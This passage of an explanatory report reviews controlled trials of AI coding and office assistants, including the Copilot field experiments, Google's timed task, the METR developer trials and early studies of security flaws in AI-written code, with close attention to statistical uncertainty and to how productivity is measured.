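Only the Microsoft result is statistically significant on its own. The manufacturer supplied 62 percent of the programmers but has only 6 percent of the weight in the combined estimate, which gives more weight to the more precise trials. The manufacturer's control group lasted only a few weeks before everyone had access. The total of 4,867 programmers therefore makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The *Management Science* abstract of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* includes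 the warning that "each experiment is noisy and results vary across experiments".

Much of the noise comes from the outcome measured, the number of pull requests a programmer completes in a week. Programmers completed none in 63 percent of weeks at Microsoft and 87 percent at Accenture, while one Microsoft programmer completed 892 in a single week, presumably with an automated script.

Accenture started an earlier trial in April 2023 but abandoned it after laying off 19,000 employees, including 42 percent of the participants. Among the 204 who stayed, Copilot users completed an estimated 39 percent fewer pull requests, but the estimate is far too imprecise to show that Copilot caused the drop. The researchers left this trial out of their main result because the records of who used Copilot were incomplete. Including it lowers the combined gain to 21 percent (interval 2 to 41).

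### From being offered Copilot to using it

The 26 percent estimate applies to people who used Copilot because their employer offered it. A manager deciding whether to buy licences also needs the intention-to-treat effect, which is the average effect across everyone offered the tool, including those who ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5 percent of the group offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminder emails in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5 percent. In April, the company gave the control group access earlier than planned because those programmers had begun asking for it.

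Cui and colleagues also report the effect of being offered Copilot, whether or not developers used it, based only on the weeks before the control groups had access. The offer raised completed pull requests by 3.9 percent at Microsoft and 9.4 percent at Accenture. Judging by their figures, Copilot use in the AI group averaged about 18 percentage points higher than in the control group at Microsoft and 50 points higher at Accenture. Dividing each effect by this difference in use gives gains for users of about 22 percent at Microsoft and 19 percent at Accenture. The division magnifies the noise too, so neither gain is statistically significant.

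| What the combined estimate measures | Change in pull requests | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Being offered Copilot (Microsoft and Accenture, early weeks) | +5% | −2 to 12% |
| Using Copilot (same companies and weeks) | +20% | −8 to 48% |
| Using Copilot (three companies, all weeks weighted equally) | +19% | −11 to 48% |
| Using Copilot (three companies, weeks weighted by the gap in use) | +26% | 6 to 46% |

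Of these estimates, only the published 26 percent is statistically significant. It gives most weight to the weeks when the AI and control groups differed most in their use of Copilot. This is sensible because weeks when both groups used Copilot about equally add mostly noise. But the researchers registered the study only afterwards, so no public record shows that they chose the weighting before seeing the results.

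They also compared programmers before and after they adopted Copilot, without relying on the random offers, and found a gain of only 6 percent (interval 3 to 10). This estimate is more precise but open to selection effects, since programmers may have adopted Copilot when their work was changing anyway. The two results are just compatible, because 6 percent lies at the bottom of the randomised estimate's interval. A gain of 10 percent would fit the evidence about as well as a gain of 40 percent.

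### What a pull request counts

A pull request can contain a one-line correction or a week's work. Cui and colleagues argue that the typical size stays fairly stable within a company, and they compare each programmer with their own earlier output. But sizes differ a lot between companies. Pull requests are rare at Accenture because they change software that clients are already using and go through several rounds of review. An 18 percent gain at Accenture means about one extra pull request every ten months, while a 27 percent gain at Microsoft means one every four weeks.

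The number of pull requests would also rise if Copilot led people to split their work into smaller pieces. The number of commits, the smaller steps that programmers save as they work, provides a rough check. It rose by 14 percent (interval −6 to 33), less than the number of pull requests did. This is consistent with slightly smaller pull requests, but both estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

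Counting output can also understate the benefit. Programmers spend part of their week on meetings, planning and reviewing other people's code, and may put the time Copilot saves into any of these. Output then rises by less than it would if they spent all the saved time coding. The researchers give this as one reason they found a smaller effect than Peng and colleagues did in their web server trial.

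Researchers have not agreed on an alternative measure of productivity. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed research on AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes. A study typically used five, so two studies can both report higher productivity while measuring quite different things.

### New hires and senior staff

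Only Microsoft supplied data on experience. Programmers who had worked there for less than the median time (somewhere between two and four years) completed 39 percent more pull requests with Copilot, and longer-serving staff completed 13 percent more. The gains were 40 percent in junior roles and 7 percent in senior ones. Neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.21 and 0.13), but Cui and colleagues state without qualification in their abstract that less experienced programmers gained more.

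Other calculations more strongly support the view that newer staff gained more. When all weeks count equally, newer staff gain 31 percent and longer-serving staff lose 18 percent, a significant difference. The effect of the offer alone also differs significantly, at 15 percent more pull requests for newer staff and 5 percent fewer for the rest. But newer staff were more likely to adopt Copilot (82 percent had by the end of the data, compared with 72 percent of the rest), so the effect of the offer combines greater use with greater benefit from use. Newer staff probably gained more at Microsoft, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the method.

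### One task for 96 Google engineers

Google also ran a timed trial, but with a more realistic task than the toy web server. In the summer of 2024, Paradis, Grey and colleagues assigned 48 of the company's software engineers to work with AI and 48 to work without it (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024). All had been at Google for at least a year and worked in their usual code editor.

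The engineers started from ten files containing 474 lines of unfamiliar code. They had to add a service that recorded a made-up product's messages in Google's internal storage system, then update the tests and make them all pass. The AI group could use code completion, a tool that adapted pasted code to the surrounding code, and a tool that wrote or changed code in response to written instructions.

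Engineers who finished took an average of 96 minutes with AI and 114 without it, a saving of 16 percent. Paradis and colleagues emphasise a saving of 21 percent, which they estimated using the logarithm of each engineer's time. This turns differences into percentages and gives very slow engineers less influence. They also adjusted for how much each engineer normally coded, how senior they were and how often they used AI.

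The choice of adjustments matters because, by chance, the AI group had more engineers who coded for at least five hours a day (44 percent, compared with 28 percent of the control group). These engineers were about 32 percent faster whether or not they had AI. Adjusting only for knowledge of the programming language and the type of task gives a saving of 26 percent, but part of that saving comes from the AI group's larger share of these faster engineers.

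The interval for the preferred estimate runs from −0.51 to 0.03 on the logarithmic scale, or from 40 percent less time with AI to 3 percent more. This adjusted estimate is not statistically significant (p = 0.086), but a simple comparison of the logarithms is (p = 0.038). Random assignment makes the simple comparison valid too, so the adjusted estimate doesn't refute it. The two results together show that a chance difference between two groups of 48 can decide whether a result counts as significant.

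Very short times are another weakness. The shortest recorded time was 4.4 minutes, on a task the researchers had expected to take at least 30. Taking logarithms gives such values a lot of influence, and this one alone would lower its group's typical time by about 6 percent.

Engineers in the control group had to switch off AI features that they could normally use every day at Google. Some of these engineers may have been slower than people who had never worked with AI, which would make the time saving look larger.

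Paradis and colleagues found hints that senior engineers and those who coded more gained most from AI, the reverse of the pattern at Microsoft, but neither result was statistically significant. They suggest that on a complex task engineers still had to check and edit the AI's code, which is easier for people who spend more of their day coding.

### Email, documents and meetings

The experiments on press releases and memos did not time email, which makes up a lot of writing at work. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied Microsoft 365 Copilot, a different product from GitHub's coding assistant. Within Microsoft's office software, it can summarise email conversations, draft text and list follow-up tasks from video meetings. Sixty-six large firms recruited 7,137 employees, gave a random half of them access and withheld it from the rest for up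 to six months.

The first version of the study by Dillon and colleagues covered 6,000 workers. Those who used the tool spent 3 fewer hours a week on email (25 percent less), and everyone offered it spent 1.4 fewer hours on average. The May 2025 version covers all 7,137 workers and reports savings of 3.6 hours (31 percent) for regular users and 1.3 hours for everyone offered the tool, which is 11 percent of the 11.7 hours a week that workers averaged on email before the trial.

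The larger figure, 3.6 hours, depends on who counts as a user. Over 90 percent of those offered the tool tried it, but the average person used it in only 41 percent of weeks. Dillon and colleagues defined regular users as people who used it in at least half the weeks, and divided the average saving by the share who became regular users because of the offer. This assumes that everyone else saved nothing. If occasional users also saved time, the figure is too high because it includes their savings. Counting everyone who ever tried the tool as a user gives about 1.4 hours.

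The researchers measured time on email as sessions in Outlook, Microsoft's email program, and a session continued as long as the worker opened another email within 15 minutes. Seven one-minute emails opened at ten-minute intervals therefore count as about an hour of email time, but only seven minutes if read in a row. Regular users grouped their email into fewer sessions and gained about four hours a week in blocks of at least 30 minutes without email. Some of the time saved may therefore reflect fewer interruptions rather than less work on email.

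In a companion report on the same experiment, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), Microsoft researchers found that users spent only half an hour less each week reading email. That saving is much smaller than the fall in session time, probably because reading time leaves out most of the gaps between emails. Fewer interruptions are still valuable, but an employer shouldn't expect to reassign three hours of every user's week.

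For documents, the researchers measured the calendar time, including nights and weekends, from the first edit until 90 percent of all edits were complete.

| Outcome | Average before the trial | Estimated change for regular users | Significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All documents, time to complete | 187 hours | −10 hours (5%) | No |
| Documents with several editors | 288 hours | −73 hours (25%) | Yes |
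| Documents with one editor | 158 hours | +1 hour | No |
| Documents completed per week | 0.76 | +0.07 | No |
| Time in video meetings per week | 5.2 hours | +0.2 hours | No |

The improvement for shared documents may be partly luck. Before the trial, the AI group had taken about 23 hours longer than the control group to finish such documents. The researchers measured each group's change from its own starting point, so if that early difference was due to chance, some of the later improvement was a return to normal. Documents with one editor are the closest match to Noy and Zhang's experiment, and the saving on them was close to zero. That doesn't contradict their 40 percent saving, because a document can take just as many days to finish even if someone spends fewer hours writing it.

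Workers used the tool most often in meetings, yet spent no less time in them. In *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot*, Dillon and colleagues suggest that people can change how they handle their own inbox, but need their coworkers' agreement to shorten a meeting, and few of those coworkers had the tool. The researchers also suggest that automatic summaries may make meetings more useful, so that teams move more work into them.

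### What stood in for accuracy

None of these trials measured how often finished work contained mistakes. The programming trials recorded some signs of quality, while the office trial recorded almost none.

The share of builds that succeed is one sign of code quality. A build turns code into a working program, and it fails if the code contains certain kinds of error. At Microsoft, the success rate hardly changed among Copilot users. At Accenture, it fell by 17 percent (interval 3 to 31), which would take it from about 51 percent of builds to 42. The number of builds there rose by 92 percent. If both changes applied to a typical programmer, successful builds would have risen by about 60 percent and failed ones would have more than doubled.

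Cui and colleagues suggest that programmers may have accepted Copilot's code and then built the program to see whether it worked. This need not harm the finished software, because the programmer sees a failed build immediately and can fix the code. But a program that builds successfully can still give wrong answers.

Reviews are a better sign of quality, since a colleague has read the code. The average share of reviewers who approved a pull request at Microsoft rose by about 10 percent, from 60 percent to 66 percent. There was no clear change in comments, conflicts with other people's changes or the time until the code joined the project. These results are evidence against a large drop in quality at Microsoft. But the reviewers were not blinded and did not grade the work against a fixed standard, and if Copilot led to smaller pull requests, those would have been easier to approve.

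Google's engineers had to write code that passed a set of tests. These tests had the same limits as those for the web server, and the researchers report no separate review of the finished programs.

Dillon and colleagues saw none of the text that workers wrote. They could tell that regular users replied to about as many email conversations as before but opened 14 percent fewer emails, perhaps because they read summaries instead. The time saved would have counted even if a summary left out a deadline or a worker based a reply on a wrong summary. The trial is therefore evidence that people spent less time in their inboxes, but it can't show whether they made more mistakes.

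### Company interests and newer tools

The companies had a stake in all these results. Microsoft sells both Copilots and employed two of the six researchers behind the programming trials and three of the four behind the office trial. Its marketing team recruited the 66 firms, which were keen to try the product early. The companies ran the three programming trials to help decide how widely to adopt the tool, and gave the data to the researchers afterwards. Google's researchers were evaluating their own company's tools and acknowledge that they couldn't fully remove the risk of bias. As in the web-server trial, the companies had the most room to influence the design, such as who took part, what was measured and when the trial ended.

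The tools in these trials date from 2022 to 2024. Microsoft has since studied its engineers' use of two coding agents in early 2026. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) estimate that adopters completed 24 percent more pull requests than they would have without the agents (interval 14.5 to 33.7). This is close to the earlier 26 percent, but these engineers already had code completion and chat, so the agents' effect is in addition to any from those tools. The engineers also chose whether to adopt the agents, so this was not a randomised trial. Murphy-Hill and colleagues warn that counting pull requests rewards small, frequent ones and may miss drawbacks such as more complicated code.

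More pull requests also mean more work for reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company that told its programmers to double their output with AI. After ten months, pull requests per person had nearly doubled, and the extra ones were larger, so people weren't just splitting the same work into more pull requests. But the amount of code waiting for review outgrew the time reviewers had. This was not a randomised trial either, but it suggests that AI may save programmers time in writing code while adding to the time their colleagues spend reading it, which a count of each programmer's pull requests doesn't measure.

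## Experienced programmers on their own projects: the METR trials of 2025 and 2026

Counting pull requests can't show whether programmers did more work or split the same work into smaller pieces. METR avoided this problem by having programmers describe their tasks before it randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. In its first trial, in early 2025, programmers took longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools later that year. The estimates suggested that AI saved time, but METR considers the result unreliable because so many people were unwilling to work without AI.

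### Real tasks and a coin flip

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who regularly worked on large open-source projects, including scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library. On average, the projects were ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and the programmers had worked on theirs for five years.

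Each programmer listed tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split larger ones into pieces of two hours or less where possible. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each one. They finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without.

When AI was allowed, the programmers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat window and an agent that can search the project, edit files and run commands. They usually ran it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two models from Anthropic. The programmers recorded their screens, reported their own working time and submitted the code to the project, where another contributor usually reviewed it. The reported time includes any fixes the reviewer asked for. The researchers paid the programmers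 $150 an hour.

Nobody invented these tasks for the study, as Peng and colleagues did with their toy web server.

### Slower work that felt faster

Tasks took 19 percent longer when programmers could use AI (interval 2 to 39 percent), and three-quarters of the programmers were slower with it. Before starting, the programmers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. The researchers also described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine learning specialists and offered them money for accurate predictions. The economists predicted an average saving of 39 percent, and the machine learning specialists 38 percent.

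Even if AI added only 2 percent to the time tasks took, the lower end of the interval, the programmers' belief that it had saved them 20 percent was wrong by 22 percentage points.

The developers misjudged AI's overall effect on their speed, but they were reasonably good at judging how tasks compared. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, both with and without AI. They also had some idea of where AI would help most. It didn't slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, and the less time they expected it to save, the more it slowed them down.

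The programmers may have misjudged their speed partly because AI made the work easier without making it quicker. One said that tasks with AI "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69 percent kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues doubt that all of them did so only because they misjudged their speed, so the tool probably had some value besides saving time.

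The researchers had people label 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds, and kept the 74 recordings that were complete and matched the reported times. With AI, programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reviewing AI output and doing nothing visible on screen. Waiting took only about 4 percent of the time on tasks with AI allowed, and reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9 percent, so neither alone can explain the whole slowdown.

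### Five explanations with some support

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence on the other ten. They warn that comparing small subsets of the 246 tasks can only suggest causes.

The first supported cause of the slowdown is over-optimism about AI. Programmers were free to ignore AI, so having access to it could slow them down only if they used it on tasks where they wrongly expected it to save time.

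They also knew their projects very well, which left AI less to contribute. AI slowed them more on types of task they considered themselves experienced in, and on tasks they could do without looking anything up. One programmer said that, on a specialised part of the code he maintained himself, "there is no way agent mode can do better than me". AI seemed more useful on unfamiliar work. A programmer using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change) for the first time thought AI had saved him three hours. This is weak evidence on its own, because it is another guess about how long the work would have taken without AI.

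The size of the projects was a third problem. One programmer reported that AI made odd changes to other parts of the code, which took time to find and remove. The same programmer said that on one large restructuring it "introduced as many errors as it fixed".

The AI's output was also often unusable. Programmers accepted fewer than 44 percent of Cursor's suggestions. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI code, and 56 percent said they often had to make major changes. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before deleting everything and solving it himself.

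The last supported cause is that the AI lacked knowledge nobody had written down. A maintainer may know that a strange-looking line must stay because older programs depend on it, but that reason isn't in the code the model is given. One participant compared AI to a new contributor who doesn't know the right place to make a change.

All five causes are consistent with the different result in the web-server trial, where the program was new, short and fully specified, so no participant had years of knowledge about it.

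### What the researchers could and couldn't rule out

Several of the other explanations, if true, would mean that the experiment itself produced the slowdown. The table shows how the estimate changes when Becker and colleagues restrict the data or measure time differently.

| Data used | Extra time with AI |
| --- | --- |
| All tasks | 19% |
| Without 25 early tasks assigned by a different random method | 20% |
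| Only programmers who left no task unfinished by accident | 21% |
| Only programmers who used similar editors with and without AI | 24% |
| Recorded tasks, by self-reported time | 24% |
| The same recorded tasks, by length of recording | 25% |
| Extreme assumptions about missing review times | 14% to 23% |

Programmers used AI in only 3 of the 54 recordings of tasks where it was banned, at least once apparently by accident. Where AI was allowed, they did not use it in about 16 percent of recordings, which would make any effect of AI look smaller.

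Programmers might also have done more on each task because AI made extras easier to add. They wrote 47 percent more lines of code per forecast hour with AI, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.16), and the extra lines may just be wordier code. Those who said AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed less than the others, though they should have been slowed more if this explanation were right.

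The results may still be distorted. Participants knew they were in a study of AI, and several said this sometimes led them to use it when it wasn't helping. They also chose the order of their tasks, so they could have done the ones without AI when they were freshest. No participant reported doing this, but the researchers couldn't observe their whole working week.

### Objections to the first trial

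Sixteen programmers is a small sample. Lijo calculates that, with this much noise, the trial had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if it was about 25 percent or larger. Detecting a 10 percent slowdown as reliably would take about 1,350 tasks and proportionally more programmers. In the actual trial, only a measured slowdown of about 17 percent or more would have been statistically significant. The 19 percent slowdown it measured may therefore be too high, for the same reason as the 55.8 percent saving in the small Copilot trial.

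Other programmers might also respond differently. To allow for this, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* assumes that trials of AI assistance vary as much as trials in medicine and economics do. If so, the probability that AI slows such programmers on average is between 66 and 79 percent, and a repeat trial could find anything from 55 percent less time to 193 percent more. These ranges are wide mainly because of the assumption, since a single trial cannot show how much trials differ. They are a good reason not to generalise from 16 people, but they don't undermine the result for the people and tasks METR studied, where the estimate falls by only one or two points.

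Another objection is that participants didn't know the tools well enough. Nearly all had used chatbots, but only 44 percent had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among those who had, and no sign of improvement when they left out each person's first eight tasks with AI. The only programmer recorded as having more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was about 25 percent faster with AI, which suggested that long practice might help. But after publication, a second participant told the researchers that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. He had been slower with AI, and including him brings the estimated effect of AI for highly experienced users to about zero. Two people are too few to settle the question, but there is little evidence that practice would have removed the slowdown.

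The choice of tasks is a stronger objection. Participants described the work as normal, but one said it was "sampled from the small end" of what he usually did. Short, clearly defined tasks should suit AI, but an expert can also start typing at once. The trial left out design discussions and reviews of other people's code. It also didn't test new or unfamiliar projects, where the researchers say AI may well save a lot of time.

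Hourly pay gave participants no reason to hurry. Becker and colleagues chose it because a bonus for each finished task could have encouraged people to split their work or lower their standards. The rate was the same with and without AI, so hourly pay would explain the slowdown only if people dawdled more when they had AI.

### How the choice of average changes the result

The 19 percent comes from a model of the logarithm of each task's time:

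log(time) = *a* + *b* × AI + *d* × log(forecast time without AI) + chance variation.

The variable AI is 1 if the programmer was allowed to use AI and 0 if not. The forecast, made before the coin flip, adjusts for differences in task size. The estimate of *b* is about 0.172, which means tasks took 18.8 percent longer with AI allowed (e^0.172 − 1). In this average, a task that takes half as long cancels out one that takes twice as long.

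If AI halves the time needed for one hour-long task and doubles it for another, the total rises by 25 percent, from 120 minutes to 150. The more AI's effect varies between tasks, the worse its effect on total time looks compared with its effect on a typical task.

In his October 2026 re-analysis, Lijo calculated both averages from METR's data, with intervals suited to small numbers of people.

| Extra time with AI | Adjusted for forecasts (95% interval) | Unadjusted (95% interval) |
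| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical task | 18.8% (−0.2 to 41.6) | 23.0% (0.8 to 50.0) |
| Total hours | 24.0% (0.4 to 53.2) | 33.7% (8.7 to 64.4) |

Times varied more on tasks with AI, and this accounts for most of the gap between 19 and 24 percent. Lijo found little sign that the effect depended on task length.

The interval for the typical task now just includes zero, whereas METR's own began at 2 percent. With so few participants, whether the result is significant can depend on how the interval is calculated. A small effect in either direction is hard to rule out, but all four estimates are clearly incompatible with a saving as large as the programmers believed.

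Neither average shows how often AI helped. Programmers did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. Suppose three tasks with AI took 20, 40 and 60 minutes, and three similar ones without it took 10, 30 and 50. AI might have added ten minutes to every task and never helped. But the times would be the same if AI had helped on two of the three tasks, cutting one from 30 minutes to 20 and another from 50 to 40, and had lengthened the third from 10 to 60.

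Lijo applied this reasoning to the full data and found that AI could have helped on as few as 3 percent of tasks or as many as 82 percent. Even this range does not include sampling error. AI may therefore have saved time on most tasks and wasted a great deal of it on a few, even though it slowed programmers down by 19 percent on average.

### Fixes after review

The trial does not provide an error rate, but the time programmers spent on fixes after review gives a rough idea of how much was wrong with the code they submitted. Lijo found this time recorded for 230 tasks, where it averaged 14.9 minutes with AI and 9.7 without. The difference of 5.2 minutes is not statistically significant (interval −0.6 to 12.1).

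More time spent on fixes after review could mean more mistakes, but reviewers may also ask for a different style or extra tests, and the measure leaves out any mistakes they missed. Becker and colleagues judged the submitted code to be of similar quality with and without AI, and every participant said they submitted only high-quality work. The projects had strict standards and the programmers cared about meeting them, so if the AI drafts were worse, the programmers probably made up much of the difference by working longer before submission. A less careful team might have saved time with the same drafts but let more errors through.

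### The follow-up trial

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, by which time many programmers were using coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Ten participants came from the first trial and 47 were new. They supplied over 800 tasks from 143 projects, some smaller and newer than those in the first trial. As before, they described each task before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI.

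| Participants | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First trial, 16 programmers | +19% | +2 to +39% |
| Follow-up, 10 returning programmers | −18% | −38 to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15 to +9% |

Neither follow-up result is statistically significant, but the returning programmers' result differs markedly from the first trial's. If the two estimates were independent, chance would produce a difference this large only about 2 percent of the time. They are not independent, however, and the ten programmers who returned may never have been typical of the original 16.

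The choice of average matters here too, but in the other direction. Lijo estimates that the returning programmers saved 25 percent of their total hours, compared with 18 percent on the typical task.

### When people won't work without AI

METR considers the follow-up data an unreliable guide to how much AI now helps, mainly because of selection. More programmers than before said they didn't want to do half their work without AI, even though the study paid them for tasks of their own choosing. One programmer invited back from the first trial was torn, wanting to help the research but also saying, "I really like using AI!" Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

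In surveys of the programmers who did join, 30 to 50 percent said they had left out tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20 hours without it.

A trial can understate the time AI saves if programmers hold back the tasks where it helps most. Suppose ten tasks are equally long, and AI saves 50 percent of the time on four of them and 5 percent on the other six. The true average saving is 23 percent, but without the first four the trial would measure 5 percent. Randomly assigning the remaining tasks doesn't correct this, because randomisation can only balance the tasks that programmers submit.

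METR had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse because people lost less money by refusing. Some participants also abandoned tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people mostly gave up on the hard ones, the tasks they completed without AI were too easy for a fair comparison, which again understates AI's benefit.

Time had also become harder to record, because a programmer may give an agent one task and work on something else until it finishes. Counting the whole wait exaggerates the time the task took, but counting none of it may leave out time spent checking on the agent. Some participants also said that they wrote more tests or documentation, or better or worse code, depending on whether they had AI, so the times with and without AI aren't always for the same finished work.

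METR concludes that AI probably sped up these programmers more in early 2026 than a year before, and that its estimates likely understate the effect. The direction of the results and participants' comments support the first conclusion well, but the size of the true saving remains a guess. TFD (2026) tried to make that guess more systematic in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. The public data show an overall saving of 6 percent, with 12 percent on tasks where programmers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5 percent on the rest. The largest estimate for any one programmer was 25 percent.

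TFD then assumed that half the tasks and half the people were missing, and that they resembled the cases where AI had helped most. This raised the estimated overall saving to about 20 percent. TFD chose the assumptions to favour a large saving and gives no confidence intervals. But even 20 percent could be too low if AI can cut many of the missing tasks from 20 hours to two.

The first trial may have had the same problem, though probably to a lesser degree than the follow-up, because far fewer programmers depended on AI in early 2025. Becker and colleagues note that people who relied heavily on AI may have been less willing to take part. No one said so during recruitment, but one participant later said he would probably not join again for this reason.

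### Six ways to redesign the experiment

METR lists six approaches it could take instead, each with a drawback. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade people to work without AI for a few days, but would reveal less about ordinary working life. Giving everyone a fixed task would stop participants from holding back the tasks most suitable for AI, but researchers would then be choosing the task, which was the main weakness of the web-server trial.

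A third option is to randomly assign each programmer to use AI for every task or for none. Programmers could then no longer choose which tasks to submit based on the risk of having to do each one by hand. But keen AI users would be even less likely to join if they might lose it completely. The trial would also need many more participants, because it would compare different people, whose speeds vary greatly.

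The other three do not use random assignment to AI or no AI. Researchers could analyse records of how people already use AI, improve their survey questions, or test how well agents complete tasks by themselves. METR pursued the first two in 2026.

### Transcripts and surveys in place of a control group

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members' work with Claude Code in January 2026. A language model read each transcript and estimated how long an experienced programmer would have needed without AI. Dividing these estimates by the time the staff spent gives speedups of about 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person. The person with the largest speedup also ran the most agents at once, more than two on average. Trials in which people do one task at a time could miss gains from running several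 agents at once.

The top of this range is far above any trial result, and METR treats each person's figure as a soft upper limit. People turn to an agent when they expect it to help, so the records leave out work where it wouldn't. In a sample of 34 that people checked, most of the model's time estimates were longer than theirs. The agents also did work that nobody would otherwise have done. Of eight finished changes that one staff member examined, three or four would not have existed without AI, and these made up about 47 percent of the estimated time.

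That last problem affects any measure of time saved once people choose their tasks with AI in mind. METR (2026) gives the example of a programmer who writes four documents and four pull requests in a day, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request, and the programmer switches to four documents and eight pull requests. With AI, the original work would take six hours instead of eight, a saving of 25 percent. The new work takes eight hours instead of twelve, a saving of 33 percent. Under simplifying assumptions, the real gain in value lies between these two figures, which move further apart when AI makes some tasks very quick. The trials' estimates also fall somewhere between the two measures, because participants listed tasks knowing that they might or might not have AI.

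METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers, between February and April 2026, how AI had changed the value of their work as well as its speed. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. They thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and expected that figure to reach 2.5 by March 2027.

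There are good reasons to doubt these answers. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts were probably more likely to do so. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven people gave at least two estimates of ten times or more. Two of them had public work that METR could check, and it concluded that both had overstated the gain. March 2025 also falls within the first trial, whose participants believed they were faster when measurements showed they were slower. The survey covered different people and asked a different question, so the trial doesn't disprove its answers, but it shows why they can't replace a measurement.

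Even an accurate measure of coding speed would not measure how much more a researcher achieves. METR (2026) considers this question for a researcher who produces eight times as much code. One standard economic model multiplies the inputs together, each raised to an exponent that reflects its importance. If code had an exponent of one quarter and the other inputs stayed the same, eight times the code would produce 8^0.25, or about 1.7, times the value.

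## What the finished work is like afterwards: security, maintenance and understanding

Most of the trials so far stopped timing when people submitted their work. A program can take up more time after that if attackers find a flaw in it, another programmer struggles to change it, or its author does not understand it well enough to repair it. Researchers have studied these problems in separate experiments, most of them small.

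### Security flaws in code written with early models

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave participants, mostly university students, five short programming problems with well-known security traps. They randomly chose who could use a version of Codex, the model behind the first Copilot. After exclusions, 33 people had worked with it and 14 without. The AI group typed requests into a separate window and could copy the answers. Both groups could search the web and had up to two hours. The table shows the share of each group whose answer contained no security mistakes.

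| Task | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encrypt and decrypt a message (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message to prove who sent it (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text (C) | 21% | 14% |

In the file task, as in the Copilot web-server trial, a path could lead out of the permitted folder. Codex often wrote code that checked only whether the path started with the folder's name, so "/safedir/../passwords.txt" would pass. In the signing task, Codex often chose a library described as insecure in its own documentation. The AI group also gave correct answers less often on the encryption, signing and database tasks, by 9 to 12 percentage points.

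The evidence is weaker than the phrase "significantly less secure code" in Perry and colleagues' abstract suggests. The control group had only 14 people, so one person changes a rate by 7 percentage points. When the five tasks were combined and adjusted for experience, the odds of a secure answer were about half as high with AI (a ratio of 0.53), but the interval runs from 0.28 to 1.02, which just includes 1, or no difference. The paper also has conflicting figures for SQL injection, an attack in which someone types a command where the program expects data. The share of the control group whose code allowed it is 7 percent in the text but 21 percent in the results table. The AI group's share, 36 percent, is significantly different from the lower figure but not from the higher one.

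On every task, the AI group nevertheless rated its answers as more secure, on average, than the control group did. People who trusted the model more tended to write less secure code. On the file task, AI users who wrote insecure code rated their trust in the model at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for those who wrote secure code. Distrust may have led people to check more, or people who knew more about security may have both distrusted the model and written better code. Only 1 percent of prompts to Codex mentioned security.

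Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Lost at C*, using a weaker Codex model. They had students write a shopping-list program in C, a language in which memory errors are easy to make and dangerous. The assistant suggested code as the students typed, much as Copilot did. Of the 105 students who signed up, 58 handed in code within the two weeks allowed, 29 in each group. Three researchers then spent 66 person-hours reading every program without knowing which group it came from.

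Functions that compiled, meaning the computer could turn them into a working program, averaged 2.21 severe security bugs in the AI group and 2.09 in the control group. Per line of code, the AI group had up to 22 percent fewer severe bugs. Sandoval and colleagues concluded that AI users produced severe bugs at a rate no more than 10 percent above the control group's. The data ruled out a larger increase for all functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly did not for those that also passed the tests (p = 0.06). Both p-values are for bugs per line, which favours the AI group more than bugs per function does, because longer code lowers the rate even if the number of bugs stays the same.

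*Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) wrongly describes the result as 10 percent more security bugs with AI. The 10 percent was the limit the researchers chose for their test, not an increase they measured.

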